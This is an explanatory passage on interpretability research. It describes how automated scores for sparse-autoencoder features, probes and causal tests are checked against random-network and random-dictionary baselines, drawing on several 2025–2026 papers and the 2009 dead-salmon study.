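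A dictionary can contain hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers label them with a language model, which reads the passages that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. A second model, or the same one in a new prompt, uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. The automated interpretability score measures how good these predictions are. Scores from different tests aren't comparable. For example, *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages per feature, ten of them random, so a model that always predicted "not active" would be right about 71% of the time.

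### Untrained transformers with readable features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- The trained model.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
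- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept.
- A control with the trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while those of the control were near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions broadly similarly well. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

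Features from the control, which had trained weights but inconsistent input, scored far worse than features from random networks that received ordinary text. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on each token having the same embedding every time. It is also a poor measure of the autoencoder's quality, since on the model with a billion parameters, a tiny autoencoder scored about as well as the standard one, although their reconstructions clearly differed in quality.

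The features themselves did differ. One feature in the untrained model responded to the word "papers", and one in a model with random layers responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. A feature in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, computed from the share of a feature's activation that falls on each token. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "papers", and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way. The control with random embeddings also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature represents an abstract concept. However, only the trained model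 had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

The researchers tested one family of models and one collection of text. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found learned features, not that sparse autoencoders fail to find them. They first called the paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and in the later title they attribute the problem to the scores.

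### What random layers preserve

A random network still carries structure from its input, much as random convolutional networks preserve the outlines in a photograph. The list $(3, 4)$ from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer multiplies every list by the random matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns $(3, 4)$ into $(-5, 5.5)$ and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(-1, 1.1)$. The new list is 5 times the new direction, so one active feature still describes it, even though the direction has changed.

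Real layers also contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with one hidden layer could even make word vectors easier to describe with few features. They left open whether language models mostly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

The random network does respond consistently to "papers", so the autoencoder's feature reflects a real response, but this doesn't show that training produced it. Tests on concepts that a network can't simply copy from its input should therefore separate trained from random networks, and some do. In *InterPLM* (2024), autoencoders on randomized protein models still found features for single amino acids, which are the models' tokens, but none for the complex biological concepts tested.

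*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that reads features from a model's raw activations without an autoencoder. Its average scores were 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for a random one, with similar gaps for Gemma and Mistral. None of the 175 concepts reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the random Mistral model. These figures come from a single random version of each model.

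Researchers can also train the autoencoder several times from different random starts and check which features return. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a feature as returning if another run contains a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In a main setting, on the trained language model GPT-2, 52% of features returned in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. On a random GPT-2, the share that returned in nearly every run fell sharply, although the automated scores could still be high.

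Stability across runs distinguishes the trained network from the random one, but an unstable feature isn't necessarily meaningless. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary had about 16,000 features, so separate runs on the random network may have learned features for different tokens. On the trained model, the unstable features tended to lie in the same small group of dimensions from run to run, and each run may have divided that space differently.

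### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they ran a standard analysis on the scans, they found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, about 500 of 10,000 inactive spots would appear active by chance.

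*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the name to any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the mechanism in question. A correction for multiple tests removes the simplest cases. It doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but no better than the result from a random network. The paper therefore proposes using random networks as the comparison. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

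$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative movie reviews better than chance, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the 100 random versions. A probe can still detect a word like "awful" after random layers have processed it. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a more sensitive test might have found a significant difference. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did better than the random versions.

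The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. It explained about 45% of the variation using the embeddings alone and about 38% after random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, so most of this geographical knowledge was learned in the embeddings rather than in the layers above them. Randomizing the embeddings too would have tested whether the model had learned any geography at all. Papers that use a random-network control therefore need to state which parts of the network they randomized.

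### Random dictionaries for a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder to test whether its dictionary had learned anything, regardless of what the model had learned.

The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

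Next they trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One version had fixed random directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
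| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept test picks the single feature most closely related to a concept, such as sentiment, and measures how well it predicts that concept, with guessing scoring 0.50. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Its score is the average of how often the intended fact (such as the country) changes and how often other facts (such as the language) stay the same.

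Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Across layers and models, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the concept test and 20 of 30 on the editing test, though each version was run only three times. The summary reports baseline scores of 0.69 on the concept test and 0.73 on the editing test, against 0.72 on both for the fully trained version, but those two scores come from different baselines.

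The editing scores should also be compared with the score for an edit that changes nothing. That score would be about 0.5, because the country would never change and the other facts would always stay the same. Random directions scored only slightly higher. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished them.

The best-performing baseline was also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to a feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the baseline had a lot of room to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68. This partly answers the objection that the baseline was not random enough, but the tighter limit still allows a similarity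 of 0.31.

The automated interpretability scores were 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the version with directions near their random starting values. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This fits the score's design, since it measures when a feature is active, not its direction. An autoencoder with a trained encoder can therefore have well-described features even if its directions are nearly random.

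The researchers call their findings a critique of the evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Others have begun to run such baselines on their own results. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), researchers used an autoencoder to detect whether a model had been trained further. A single random dictionary also detected the further training, so they did not present the result as evidence about the autoencoder's features.

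### Tests that change a feature

A readable label describes when a feature is active but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Causal tests check this by changing the feature and observing the output. Any change of the same size might have as much effect, so to rule this out, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labeled group of features with random groups that have the same size and distribution across layers.

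Causal tests also need random controls because their scores can be misleading. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the features whose estimated effect on the output was above a fixed threshold. It found 328 with the trained autoencoder, 225 with a random decoder and 3,040 with a random encoder. The random encoder activated nearly all features at once, so many more of them had some effect.

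Another kind of causal test starts from a guess about the algorithm a network follows. The researcher matches the steps of the algorithm to parts of the network's activations, swaps in activations from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), the output of random networks changed as predicted more than 80% of the time when the matching could be a nonlinear function. The paper also proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match always exists if nothing limits the function. Restricting it to linear functions avoids this problem but may miss information the network stores nonlinearly.

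A causal test can also miss a feature that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two parts each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off one part doesn't change the output, because the other part still copies the input.

### How a dictionary differs from a saliency map

Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same photograph pixel by pixel. Researchers can't compare two dictionaries this way, because the features of one need not have counterparts in the other, so Heap and colleagues compared average scores instead. Guided Backpropagation failed the image test because its maps hardly changed. The automated scores failed their test because they were alike even though the features had changed, so this result counts more against the scores than against the autoencoders.

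A saliency method applies the same formula to any network, while an autoencoder is retrained on each new network's activations and adapts to whatever structure they have. An autoencoder would therefore probably find some features even in a random network given real text.

A saliency map is also meant to explain one answer, whereas a dictionary describes what a layer represents across many texts, so even a perfect dictionary doesn't show which features produced a particular answer. An average over a dictionary is also weak evidence about any one feature. For the largest Pythia model, each dictionary had about 262,000 features, of which Heap and colleagues scored 100. An auditor who relies on a few features would need to test those, for instance by checking whether changing them affects the output more than changing random directions by the same amount.
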